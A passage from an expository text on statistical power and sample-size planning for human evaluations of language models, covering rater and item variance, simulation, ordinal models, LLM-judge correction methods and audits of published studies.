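R is the number of raters and I is the number of items. The standard deviations σ_R and σ_I describe how much the gap between the two systems varies across raters and across items, and σ_E describes the remaining noise in a single rating. The standard error is the square root of the total. Judd and colleagues code the two conditions as +1 and −1, which halves σ_R and σ_I, so their formula looks different.

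Adding items shrinks the second and third terms but not the first, so with three raters the variance cannot fall below σ_R²/3, no matter how many items they score.

Card and colleagues estimated realistic values by fitting models to several large sets of human ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their "high variance" setting, which is typical of most of those datasets, has σ_R = 0.11, σ_I = 0.14 and σ_E = 0.26. The table gives the minimum detectable effects calculated from these values, in points on a 100-point scale.

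| Raters | 100 items | 1,000 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.2 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| 30 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

An evaluation in which three raters each score 1,000 items from each system produces 6,000 ratings and can detect a difference of about 18 points. With 30 raters and 100 items, the same number of ratings can detect a difference of 7 points. The best split under these assumptions, about 43 raters and 70 items, lowers this only to 6.9 points, so researchers don't need to find the exact optimum as long as neither number is very small.

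The top row understates the smallest detectable difference because it uses a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that researchers know the standard error precisely. With only three raters, they have to estimate σ_R from three numbers, and the correct threshold when items are plentiful is about 4.3 standard errors. The smallest detectable difference with unlimited items is then about 36 points, twice the figure in the table.

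This limit applies only to claims about raters beyond those in the study. A company may want to know only what its own three reviewers think, for instance because they will make all the decisions. The first term then drops out of the calculation, and 100 items are enough to detect a difference of 7 points, or 1,000 items for 2.3 points. But the result can't be generalized to other reviewers. Most papers report findings about "human raters" in general, so their calculations must include the first term.

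The number of items limits power in the same way. Judd and colleagues plot the power to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations when everyone judges the same items but each item appears in only one condition. Calculations from their settings show that if items account for 30% of the variance, power cannot exceed about 20% with eight items or about 70% with 32, however many participants there are. They cite a survey of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants and 12 items. A study of AI advice that uses a dozen questions has the same problem if its results are meant to apply to questions in general.

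They also offer some rules for choosing a design:

- If raters and items vary about equally, enlarge whichever sample is smaller.
- If one of them varies more, enlarge that one.
- Where possible, use every rater and every item in both conditions, because general leniency and difficulty then cancel.
- If people can judge only a few items each, give different people different items.

Giving raters different items can make a large difference without adding judging time. If 30 people judge 15 items each, the study samples 15 items when everyone gets the same set and 450 when each person gets a different set. If 450 items are too many to prepare, splitting the raters into three groups of 10, each with its own 15 items, gives 45.

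### Power by simulation

The formulas don't apply well when raters score different numbers of items, some leave early, or the planned analysis is complicated. Researchers can instead simulate many datasets with a known effect, analyse each as they would the real data, and count how often they detect the effect. Card and colleagues recommend this method because it works for almost any design.

For ratings, they generate the data from a mixed-effects model, which is a regression that allows for differences between raters and between items:

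rating = β₀ + W₀ + I₀ + (β₁ + W₁ + I₁) × X + e

X is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second. W₀ is a rater's general leniency, and I₀ is how highly an item scores in general. W₁ is how much the gap between the systems for a given rater differs from the average gap, and I₁ is the same difference for a given item. The noise in a single rating is e. The simulation draws these last five terms from bell curves centred on zero, so each needs a standard deviation. The five standard deviations, the baseline β₀ and the average effect β₁ make seven parameters.

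| Parameter | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rating, β₀ | Chosen by the researcher | Chosen by the researcher |
| Average effect, β₁ | Chosen by the researcher | Chosen by the researcher |
| Spread of rater leniency, W₀ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Spread of the effect across raters, W₁ | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Spread of item scores, I₀ | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Spread of the effect across items, I₁ | 0.13 | 0.14 |
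| Noise in a single rating, e | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The example simulation uses three raters, 100 items, the high-variance setting and a true difference of 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1.

1. Choose the analysis in advance, here a mixed-effects regression that tests whether β₁ differs from zero.
2. Draw a leniency and a personal preference between the systems for each of the three raters.
3. Draw a general score and a gap between the systems for each of the 100 items.
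4. Add these up for every combination of rater, item and system, with fresh noise each time, to get 600 ratings.
5. Run the regression and record whether it finds a significant difference in the right direction.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times. The share of runs that find the difference is the power.

For this example, the variance formula predicts power of about 31%. Raising the true difference until power reaches 80% gives the minimum detectable effect. Card and colleagues found that three raters and 100 items gave too little power in this setting unless the difference was about 0.20 or more, which agrees with the 19 points in the table above.

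Card and colleagues ran 200 simulated experiments for each combination of settings. With 200 runs, a power estimate near 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is precise enough for a chart but not for choosing between 90 and 100 items. With 2,000 runs, the margin is under 2 points. The seven parameters are a more serious source of uncertainty, since few papers publish the spread between raters. Card and colleagues therefore advise calculating power for a range of plausible values. Their published notebooks cover accuracy comparisons and rating scales, and researchers can replace the default values with estimates from their own earlier data.

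Running the simulation with a true effect of zero is also useful, because about 5% of runs should then be significant. This check would have revealed a problem in the original simulations, which counted an effect as detected if it was more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With three raters and very many items, that rule would produce a significant difference between equally good systems, in one direction or the other, about 19% of the time.

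Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, corrected this with a method that adjusts the threshold to the amount of data. They also gave each simulated rater 25 items and never showed a rater the same item from both systems. In Card and colleagues' simulations, every rater scores every item, which is rare in real studies.

### Ratings are ordered categories

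Howcroft and Rieser objected mainly to how researchers analyse ratings. A six-point scale from "very disfluent" to "very fluent" is ordinal, meaning its categories have an order but the steps between them need not be equal. Moving from 5 to 6 may take a much larger improvement in the text than moving from 3 to 4. An ordinary average treats the ratings as interval data, in which all steps are the same size.

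An ordinal model assumes instead that raters have a continuous impression of quality and that thresholds divide it into categories. In the version that Howcroft and Rieser used, the ordered probit model, the probability of giving rating i is:

P(rating = i) = Φ(τᵢ − q) − Φ(τᵢ₋₁ − q)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, τᵢ is the threshold between category i and the next one up, and q is the quality of the text plus the effects of the rater and item. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the categories can have any width. A better system has a higher q, which makes the higher categories more likely.

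Howcroft and Rieser fitted this model to existing ratings of computer-generated text and used the results to simulate new experiments, with 3 or 10 ratings per text and 50, 100 or 500 items per system. They analysed each simulated dataset with both the ordinal and the linear model. The ordinal model detected the difference more often in every setting, and with 50 items it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. The advantage was largest when raters and items varied a lot and the true difference was small, and it nearly disappeared when raters and items varied very little.

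Unequal steps between rating categories distort comparisons of average ratings. If most texts score 5 or 6 and the step between those categories is wide, a real improvement changes few ratings and barely moves the average. An ordinal model estimates how wide the step is and gives those few changes more weight.

The size of the ordinal model's advantage is less certain than its direction. Howcroft and Rieser generated their data from an ordered probit model, so the ordinal analysis was correct for their data, but it may not fit real ratings as well. They ran only 100 experiments per setting. They list no effect size of zero, so the results can't be used to check whether both analyses kept false positives at 5%. These results don't justify halving a sample because a team plans to use an ordinal model. But the model requires no extra data collection, and a team can estimate the gain by simulating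 its study with ordinal data, using thresholds from a pilot.

### Common planning errors

Probably the most damaging mistake is entering judgments into a power calculator as if each came from a different person. If 10 people use model A, another 10 use model B, and each makes 30 yes-or-no judgments, a calculator given 300 judgments per group will show a minimum detectable effect of about 11 percentage points. But if judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 6.8 and the true minimum is about 30 points. Researchers who then analyse the 600 judgments as independent will get a significant result about 45% of the time when the models are equally good.

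If a study needs 393 people per group and expects 20% to drop out, it should recruit 393/0.8, or 492, per group. People often add 20% to 393 instead, which gives 472, of whom only 378 would remain. Recruiting more people restores power but doesn't make the groups comparable if different kinds of people leave each one. For example, people without a model may give up on a hard task that people with a model finish, which would make the control group look more capable than it was. Mixed-effects models can handle missing ratings, but only by assuming the ratings are missing at random, which Judd and colleagues call "highly dubious".

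Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive, and correcting for this requires a larger sample. With five independent tests at the 5% threshold and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 23%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For five tests, the threshold becomes 1%, the 1.96 in the formulas becomes 2.58, and the required sample grows by about half. For ten tests, it grows by 70%. The 80% power still applies to each test separately. If all five effects are real and the tests are independent, the chance of detecting all of them is only 33%, so one or two null results are to be expected.

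The last error is to plan for a main effect when the claim is about an interaction, which is a difference between two effects. "The model helps" is a main effect, and "the model helps novices more than experts" is an interaction. Estimating an interaction requires four group averages instead of two, each based on half as many people, so its standard error is twice as large. Detecting an interaction of the same size as the main effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many. If a study needs 2,500 people to tell 70% from 75%, it would need about 10,000 to show that the model helps novices by 5 points more than experts, and about 40,000 to show a difference of 2.5 points. The interaction needs no more people than the main effect when the model helps only novices or only experts. For example, if it helps novices by 10 points and experts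 not at all, the average effect is 5 points and the interaction is 10, so the same sample can detect either.

In the COVID-19 debate experiment described earlier, the 10.5-point gap between sceptical and mainstream judges had a standard error of about 6.4 points, calculated from the published counts. The study could therefore reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more. Reliably detecting a true gap of 10.5 points would have taken about three times as many sessions.

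## Getting more information from a fixed number of human judgments

Few research groups can triple the number of debate sessions they run, so they need to learn as much as possible from each one. Because the required sample is proportional to the variance of a judgment, halving the variance increases power as much as doubling the number of judgments. Some ways of reducing variance need only a little planning, while others require extra measurements, a model that scores answers, or assumptions that may be wrong.

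### Pairing and before-and-after measurement

The easiest improvement is usually a paired design, in which both systems answer the same prompts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured the benefit in six datasets from the WMT translation competition. Judging the two systems on separate sentences instead raised the variance of the estimated difference by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. The number of judgments would have to rise by the same percentage to compensate. In theory, pairing can reduce precision if one system does well on the items where the other does badly, but it helped for at least 98% of system pairs in every dataset.

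Having the same people work under both conditions is harder. Someone who has judged a claim after a debate can't judge the same claim afresh with a single adviser, so researchers have to give each person different items in the two conditions and vary which condition comes first. Even that doesn't work if the first condition has a lasting effect, such as a skill people learned from a chatbot.

If each person can take part in only one condition, researchers can measure the outcome before the experiment as well as after it. They can subtract the first score from the second, or use the first score as a predictor in a regression. If the two scores correlate at ρ, subtraction multiplies the required sample by 2(1 − ρ) and regression multiplies it by 1 − ρ². The table applies these factors to a study that would need 393 people per group without the first measurement.

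| Correlation between the scores | People per group, subtraction | People per group, regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 550 | 358 |
| 0.5 | 393 | 295 |
| 0.7 | 236 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 79 | 75 |

Subtracting the first score makes the estimate less precise when the correlation is below 0.5, because it adds the noise in that score, so regression is safer. A later section applies regression to an experiment on AI debate. The main drawback of asking people beforehand, apart from the time it takes, is that those who have just stated an opinion may defend it or guess what the study is about. Asking them a few days earlier makes this less likely but also tends to lower the correlation.

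### Finer outcomes than pass or fail

Recording only whether each person passed loses information about how close they came to the pass mark. If scores follow a bell curve and half of the people pass, comparing pass rates takes about 57% more people than comparing scores, or 617 per group instead of 393. Using three categories of equal size, such as "failed", "partly succeeded" and "succeeded", reduces this to about 495, and using five reduces it to about 440. The loss is greater when few people pass. Comparing pass rates takes almost three times as many people as comparing scores when 10% pass, and about 4.5 times as many when 5% pass. Tests of dangerous uplift often have this problem, since most novices fail a hard task with or without a model.

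A finer score is useful only if it measures something that matters. Suppose a model helps novices with the first three steps of a laboratory procedure but not with the fourth, where nearly everyone gets stuck. The average number of completed steps will rise even though no more people finish. Researchers who use such a score should also report the pass rate and claim only that the model improved progress on the task.

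### Choosing items on which the systems differ

Judgments of two nearly identical answers give little information about which system is better. Suppose that two chatbots give practically the same answer to 60% of prompts, and people choose between those answers at random. On the remaining prompts, 60% of people prefer chatbot B, so B wins 54% of the time overall. Detecting B's advantage takes about 1,220 judgments if the study uses all the prompts, but 194 if it uses only those with different answers.

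The 60% preference in the smaller study applies only to the selected prompts. To describe all prompts, researchers have to combine it with an even split on the rest, which brings it back to 54%. This assumes that people would see no difference between the answers left out. An automatic score used to identify which answers differ may miss differences that people would notice.

Selecting items by how one system performed on them can badly bias the comparison. If two systems each answer 70% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, then on the questions that system A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 70%. Collecting new answers from A reduces this bias, but removes it only if A's errors were purely due to chance.

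Researchers can avoid these biases by giving every item a known chance of selection, higher for items likely to be informative, and weighting each judgment by the inverse of that chance. An item with a 10% chance of selection then counts ten times as much as one certain to be included. The weighted average is unbiased, but a few items with very large weights can make it less precise than the average from an ordinary random sample.

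### Stopping early

Researchers can also save judgments by stopping once the result is clear, but testing repeatedly at the 0.05 threshold produces too many false positives. Even when two systems are equally good, the p value fluctuates as judgments arrive, and each extra test is another chance to stop when it is below 0.05 by chance. One extra test halfway through raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 8%, and testing ten times at equal intervals raises it to about 19%.

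Interim testing avoids this by fixing the number of tests in advance and using a stricter threshold for each. With the Pocock correction, the threshold is the same every time, 0.029 for two tests and 0.022 for three. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, combined this correction with a futility rule, which ends comparisons that look unlikely to become significant. They used three tests, but a version with two is easier to follow:

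1. Collect 600 of the planned 1,200 judgments and run the test.
2. If p is below 0.029, stop and report a significant difference.
3. If p is above 0.5, stop for futility.
4. Otherwise, collect the other 600 judgments and test again at 0.029.

If an ordinary study with 1,200 judgments has an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the two-test version has a calculated 74% chance of detecting the same difference and uses about 890 judgments on average. An ordinary study with 890 judgments would have a 67% chance.

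Wei and colleagues tested their three-test version by repeatedly sampling existing ratings from 4,004 comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft. It needed an average of 990 judgments per comparison to match the overall power of ordinary testing with 1,200, or about 18% fewer. When they used the saved judgments to allow up to 2,300 in comparisons that needed more, the average was about 1,200, and power increased for moderate and large differences but fell for small ones. The method therefore suits teams that compare many pairs of systems and can accept missing the smallest differences, but it may save no judgments for a team making a single comparison.

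Early stopping also makes the results harder to interpret. In the two-test example, the halfway test is significant only if the estimate is at least 10% larger than the true difference, so every study that stops there for significance overestimates the difference. The futility rule ends about 9% of studies halfway even though the difference is real, and their confidence intervals are about 1.4 times as wide as those of a full study.

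### Correcting a model judge with human labels

A language model can score thousands of answers cheaply, but its scores may be biased. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small set of human labels to correct them. The numbers in this example are invented:

1. A model judge scores 1,000 answers from 0 to 10. The average is 7.4.
2. People score a random sample of 100 of these answers. Their average is 6.9.
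3. The judge's average for the same 100 answers is 7.6, so it scores 0.7 points too high.
4. Subtracting 0.7 from 7.4 gives a corrected average of 6.7.

Human labels alone would have given an estimate of 6.9. But the judge scored the 100 sampled answers 0.2 points higher than the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly better answers. PPI lowers the estimate to correct for this.

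If the judge is poor, this adjustment mostly adds noise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies it by a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average for all answers − judge's average for the labelled answers)

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the variance of this estimate to calculate sample sizes. If the judge has scored so many answers that its overall average is practically exact, the variance is:

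variance = (σ_H² + λ²σ_J² − 2λrσ_Hσ_J) / n

Here n is the number of human labels, σ_H and σ_J are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, and r is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when λ = rσ_H/σ_J, where it equals σ_H²(1 − r²)/n. Human labels alone would give a variance of σ_H²/n, so adding the judge scores gives the same precision as multiplying the number of human labels by 1/(1 − r²). The same factor 1 − r² applies to regression on an earlier score, because in both cases a cheap measurement predicts part of the variation in an expensive one.

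With a limited number of judge scores, the gain is smaller:

equivalent human labels = n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

N is the total number of answers that the judge has scored. The table shows what 100 human labels are worth.

| Correlation r | N = 300 | N = 1,000 | N unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 106 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 174 | 236 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 217 | 369 | 526 |

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same relationship to design studies. If r² is 0.70, a study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings needs only 65, together with 2,000 judge scores. It would still need at least 60 human ratings however many judge scores were added. Kim also suggests collecting more human ratings for the kinds of item where the judge predicts them poorly. In one example, r² is 0.8 for half of the items and 0.3 for the other half, and the best split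 needs 94 human ratings. By calculation, an even split would need about 101. The largest saving Kim found from uneven splits was 12.9%, so researchers lose little by sampling evenly.

When two systems answer the same prompts, r must be the correlation between human and judge score *differences* between the systems. A judge's scores may accurately reflect which sentences are hard to translate but poorly reflect which system translated a given sentence better. Gao and colleagues therefore rank automatic metrics by the average squared correlation between these differences, which estimates the share of human annotation that each metric saves. This ranking differed substantially from one based on how well each metric reproduces the overall ranking of systems. MetricX, a trained neural metric, narrowed confidence intervals much more than BLEU, which counts overlapping words.

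Without human labels, 95% intervals calculated from the scores of GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals from PPI contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

### How much a judge can save in practice

Noise in the human ratings limits how strongly any judge's scores can correlate with them. Wei and colleagues found that real differences between translations accounted for only 23% of the variance in translation ratings from 2021. Even a perfect measure of quality could have a correlation of only about 0.48 with single ratings like these, so combining it with 100 ratings would give at most the precision of 130 ratings alone. A metric that had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality would give the precision of only 106.

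The judge's accuracy also limits how many human labels it can replace. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. Suppose that a model answers 900 of 1,000 pass-or-fail questions correctly and that the judge's verdict is also right for 900 of the answers. The most informative judge with this accuracy flags all 100 wrong answers, but also 100 correct ones. Its r² is 0.44, so 100 human labels are worth at most 180. The limit doesn't apply when a strong model judges a weaker one, but the newest models may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were even smaller than the limit allows.

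Researchers also have to use human labels to measure the judge's errors. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study how to show that a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold. They use human labels to estimate how often the judge flags real failures and how often it flags good answers, then adjust the threshold for these rates and their uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 25%, the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers, and researchers have 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. If they knew the judge's rates exactly, they could certify any model with an estimated failure rate below about 24%, according to a calculation from the published formula. When they have to estimate the rates from the 100 labels, the limit falls to about 19%. With the human labels alone it would be 18%, so the 10,000 verdicts add very little. Feng and colleagues acknowledge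 that PPI has more power, but their method shows what kind of errors the judge makes, which helps a team choose a better judge.

Other correction methods exist, and none is best everywhere. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared PPI with design-based supervised learning on four datasets of short texts. On average, both were more accurate than a small set of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did better overall, but its performance varied more between datasets.

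### Small samples and the evalstats package

The formulas for PPI assume a reasonably large number of human labels. When Gao and colleagues simulated studies with few labels, the standard PPI test produced too many false positives. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of the differences to see what chance alone would produce, was more reliable but had less power.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free Python package that chooses suitable methods for small evaluations and can apply PPI. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and the package does not report results with fewer than 15. In simulations, PPI was clearly worthwhile when r² was at least 0.4, where it increased the effective number of labels by about half, but the judge was not worth using when r² was below 0.2. Researchers must choose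 the labelled items at random, and they can't use the same items to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is.

Arawjo also warns against testing uncorrected judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations with rating scales, the risk of a false positive was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A judge with a small, consistent bias and little random error can agree closely with people and still give a precise but wrong estimate of the difference.

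The same bias can produce a false null result. In a demonstration with constructed data, a new prompt improved an assistant's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge favoured long answers. Uncorrected scores for 60 items showed a difference of −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels per condition changed the estimate to 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

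Good statistical software cannot make up for too little data. Arawjo used the evalstats package to compare eight prompts for sorting customer-support tickets. With 20 tickets, picking the winner from a bar chart would have meant choosing an inferior prompt 43% of the time. The package's intervals avoided that mistake, but they ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of samples. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out in 97% of samples.

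### Replacing respondents with simulated ones

Some researchers propose using language models in place of the people whose responses a study measures. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, argues that a well-calibrated model can estimate people's average responses at much lower cost. Part of the argument is a power calculation for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations:

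power = Φ(0.2 × √N − 1.96)

With 100 people, this gives 51.6%. With 1,000 simulated respondents, it gives more than 99.9%.

The calculation is correct for a sample of 1,000 people. But a larger simulated sample only gives a more precise estimate of how the model responds, and any gap between the model's average and the human average stays the same. Suppose an intervention has no effect on people but changes the simulated responses by 0.1 standard deviations. By the same formula, the chance of a false positive would rise from about 17% with 100 simulated respondents to 89% with 1,000.

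Yang accepts that even an infinite sample will not help if the bias is as large as the effect, and excludes safety-critical uses. As a safeguard, Yang proposes estimating the bias by comparing at least 500 simulated responses with human responses to the same prompts. But by Yang's formula, a study with 500 people would already have 99% power for the effect in the example. The procedure also ends with a human sample of the usual size, to check that both methods give the same answer. It could save money only if one calibration served many later studies, which would require the bias to stay the same from one question to the next.

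Simulated responses may be more useful as an addition to human data than as a replacement for it. Stanford University (2025) describes proposals to use them for pilot studies, for estimating sample sizes and in combination with human participants. A simulated pilot may reveal a confusing instruction, but an effect size taken from it could be badly wrong. Combining simulated and human responses is safer, because methods such as prediction-powered inference (PPI) can use the human responses to correct for errors in the simulated ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that this combination could make studies of small effects affordable, though the gain depends on how good the model's predictions are.

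*Validating language models as study participants* reports that in the few existing demonstrations with data from human subjects, calibration increased the effective sample size by at most about 15%, even with far more simulated responses than human ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36 between simulated and human responses. With a 15% increase, a study that needed 393 people per group would still need about 342.

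## How much power published human evaluations have had

Few researchers publish a sample-size calculation with a human evaluation, so readers usually have to estimate its power afterwards. That estimate depends on the number of raters, which papers often leave out; the noise in the ratings, which they rarely report; and the true difference between the systems, which nobody knows.

### Surveys from 2019 to 2022

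Card and colleagues searched the papers from EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language technology, and found 97 human evaluation experiments that compared models. Only 24% reported a significance test, while 63% marked the best score in bold or with a star, which doesn't show whether the difference was more than noise. One paper in the search mentioned a power analysis but gave too little detail to show how it worked.

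They then examined 117 comparisons, from 41 papers, in which raters had scored a new model and its best competitor on a scale. Raters judged 100 items or fewer in 69% of cases and more than 200 in 18%. Most experiments (57%) collected three ratings per item. The papers did not report the number of ratings per item for 34% of experiments, or the number of raters for 28%.

The earlier simulations showed that three raters and 100 items are too few unless the true difference is about 20 points on a 100-point scale. A developer might well care about a 5-point difference. By the variance formula given earlier, this design would detect one about 11% of the time with typical noise, and about 39% of the time with the least noisy ratings that Card and colleagues considered.

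*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a median of 100 items per human evaluation. It also cites a finding that 68 of 85 papers analysed ratings as if the steps between categories were equal, an assumption that can reduce power further.

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) measured how power increases with sample size. They split reference summaries of news articles into single facts and asked crowdworkers which of these facts appeared in summaries by 12 systems. For systems of similar quality, power was about 20% with 100 summaries and about 50% with 500. Evaluations at the time typically used 50 to 100 summaries, which was enough for 80% power only when the systems differed by more than 5 points on ROUGE-1 recall, an automatic score for how many words from the reference summary appear in a system's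 summary.

Power rose less between 100 and 500 summaries than the usual formulas predict. A single difference with 20% power at 100 summaries should have about 70% at 500. The likely reason is that the study grouped pairs of systems by ROUGE score, which matches human judgments only roughly. Some pairs in the group were probably so close in quality that power stayed low even at 500 summaries, and the 50% average may combine these with pairs that were easy to tell apart.

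Companies can afford more judgments, but they also compare systems that are very close in quality. Wei and colleagues studied 4,004 comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft, with about 600 ratings per system, and still concluded that most were underpowered. They sorted the comparisons by observed difference and looked for the point above which at least 95% were statistically significant. For English to French, this threshold was 3.8 points out of 100, while the median difference was 1.2. Among the ten language pairs with the most comparisons, only Japanese to English had a median difference above its threshold.

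These thresholds are optimistic because the method uses observed differences instead of true ones. 80% power requires a true difference roughly 40% above the threshold, which is more than 5 points for English to French. By the same rough calculation, two equally good systems would show a gap of 1.2 points or more about half the time, so a typical result for that language pair provides almost no evidence about which system is better.

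Null results from such evaluations can still get press coverage. Wei and colleagues describe a 2018 case in which a team found no significant difference between its Chinese-to-English system and human translators, and announced that the system had matched them. Other researchers re-evaluated the claim and found significant differences. They had also changed the evaluation method, so low power may not be the only reason the results differed.

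### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Typical samples have grown only a little since then. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by language models. Among the papers that gave the figures, the medians were 170 items and three raters, and the number of items ranged from 10 to 23,040. Fifteen percent of the papers did not report the number of items, and 23% did not report the number of raters.

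Of the 284 papers about long texts, only 9% reported statistical metrics, and none used a power analysis to choose its sample size. The confidence interval for the share of such papers that use one runs from zero to just over 1%. The 9% isn't comparable with the 24% that Card and colleagues found for 2019, because their figure is a share of experiments of every kind, not of papers about long texts.

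Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) covered more papers in less depth in *Who Annotates in NLP?*. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers gave the number of items for 86% of tasks, but any information about rater training for only 19%. They gave less detail about human evaluations of model output than about labelling for new datasets. Reporting improved until about 2021 and more slowly afterwards, even though the field's main conferences introduced a checklist for authors in 2022.

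Studies in which people work with an AI system are often smaller still. *SPHERE* (2025) surveyed 39 papers on such systems and found only five with more than 30 participants. A study that splits 30 people into two equal groups has a minimum detectable effect of about one standard deviation, twice the conventional "medium" effect.

Human baselines, which measure how well people do on a test that a model also takes, are harder to assess. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found comparatively few and left them out of their main comparison of reporting quality, so their audit gives little idea of how large these baseline studies usually are.

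None of these recent audits estimates power, but Card and colleagues' noise figures allow a rough calculation for the typical study that Mei and colleagues describe. With three raters, going from 100 items to 170 lowers the minimum detectable effect only from 19.2 points to 18.6, because most of the error comes from differences between the raters. If people choose between two answers to each of 170 prompts, with one independent verdict per prompt, the study can reliably detect a preference of about 61% or more, but many comparisons between current models are closer than that.

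Direct estimates of power exist for automated safety tests, which need no human judges. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines whether eight test suites could detect a halving of a model's rate of unsafe answers. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, power ranges from 14.9% for a suite with 250 prompts to 59.3% for one with 2,100. Reaching 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model. The paper can calculate power because it assumes a specific effect instead of estimating the real one, and an audit of human evaluations could do the same.

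A standard evaluation datasheet can also prompt researchers to calculate their study's power. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a paper on whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, reports power of only 33% for a comparison of two automatic metrics in response to a datasheet question. Asking the same question about human evaluations would help their readers.

### Two recent power analyses

Some recent studies plan for power, but their calculations also need checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) took its expected effects from an earlier study, in which AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, people alone 80.6%, and the two combined 89.3%. Its simulations suggested that 250 samples would give 90% power to distinguish people alone from AI alone, and that 1,500 would give the same power to distinguish the combination from AI alone.

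The simulations used the earlier study's regression coefficients, which don't match its percentages. Starting from 87.7%, the coefficients imply gaps of about 25 and 4 points, but the measured gaps were 7.1 and 1.6. The mismatch may be because the earlier regression allowed for large differences in difficulty between items, which inflates coefficients, while the simulations assumed much smaller differences. Detecting a gap of 1.6 points with 90% power would take about 8,400 independent judgments per condition, or fewer if both conditions use the same items.

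*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) shows that an effect described as weak can be fairly large. Two groups of 50 people compared four or five versions of a model, most of them designed to better understand what the user is thinking. The study was designed to detect a Kendall's W of 0.10, where 0 means no agreement between people's rankings and 1 means identical rankings. It found no strong or consistent preferences, and the paper concludes that the differences are probably subtle.

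The planned sample was large enough to detect a W of 0.10, which the paper calls "weak but perceivable agreement". But with only two versions to choose between, a W of 0.10 would mean a split of 66 to 34. Developers would usually consider that a clear win, and the study could easily miss smaller preferences. The paper also points out that its sample is well above the median of 20 for user studies at a leading conference, a figure from 2016, but a sample above that median isn't necessarily large enough to detect those smaller preferences.

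### Exaggeration and sign errors

Significant results from small studies overstate the true effect, as the earlier example with 25 people showed. The same happens with 100 people if the preference is weaker. When 55% of people truly prefer chatbot B, only about 13% of studies reach the 61 votes needed for a significant result in its favour. B's average share in those studies is 63%, which puts it 13 points above an even split instead of the true 5.

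In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommend calculating both this exaggeration and the risk of a sign error (Type S error), which is a significant result in the wrong direction. The table shows both for studies with 100 people, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| True share preferring B | Chance of a significant result | Average share for B when it wins significantly | Overstatement of B's lead | Significant results that favour A |
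|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 83% | 66% | 1.1 times | Almost none |
| 60% | 46% | 64% | 1.4 times | Almost none |
| 55% | 14% | 63% | 2.6 times | Under 1% |
| 51% | 4% | 62% | 12 times | 27% |

The significant results are similar in every row, so a reader who sees a published figure of 63% can't tell whether the true preference is 60% or 51%. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and sign errors become a problem when it falls below about 10%. At 80% power, the average overstatement is only 12%.

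Even a sample of thousands doesn't prevent these errors if the effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin discuss a study of 2,972 people which reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Earlier research had found that most influences on the sex ratio change it by about 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, this study would have had about a 6% chance of a significant result. A significant result would have had a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction, and would have overstated the size of the difference eightfold on average.

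Readers can do the same calculation for a finished evaluation if they take the assumed effect from outside the study. With three raters, 100 items and typical noise, a difference must be at least 13 points to be significant. If the true difference is 5 points, significant results will overstate it by a factor of about 3.3 on average.

### Publication bias

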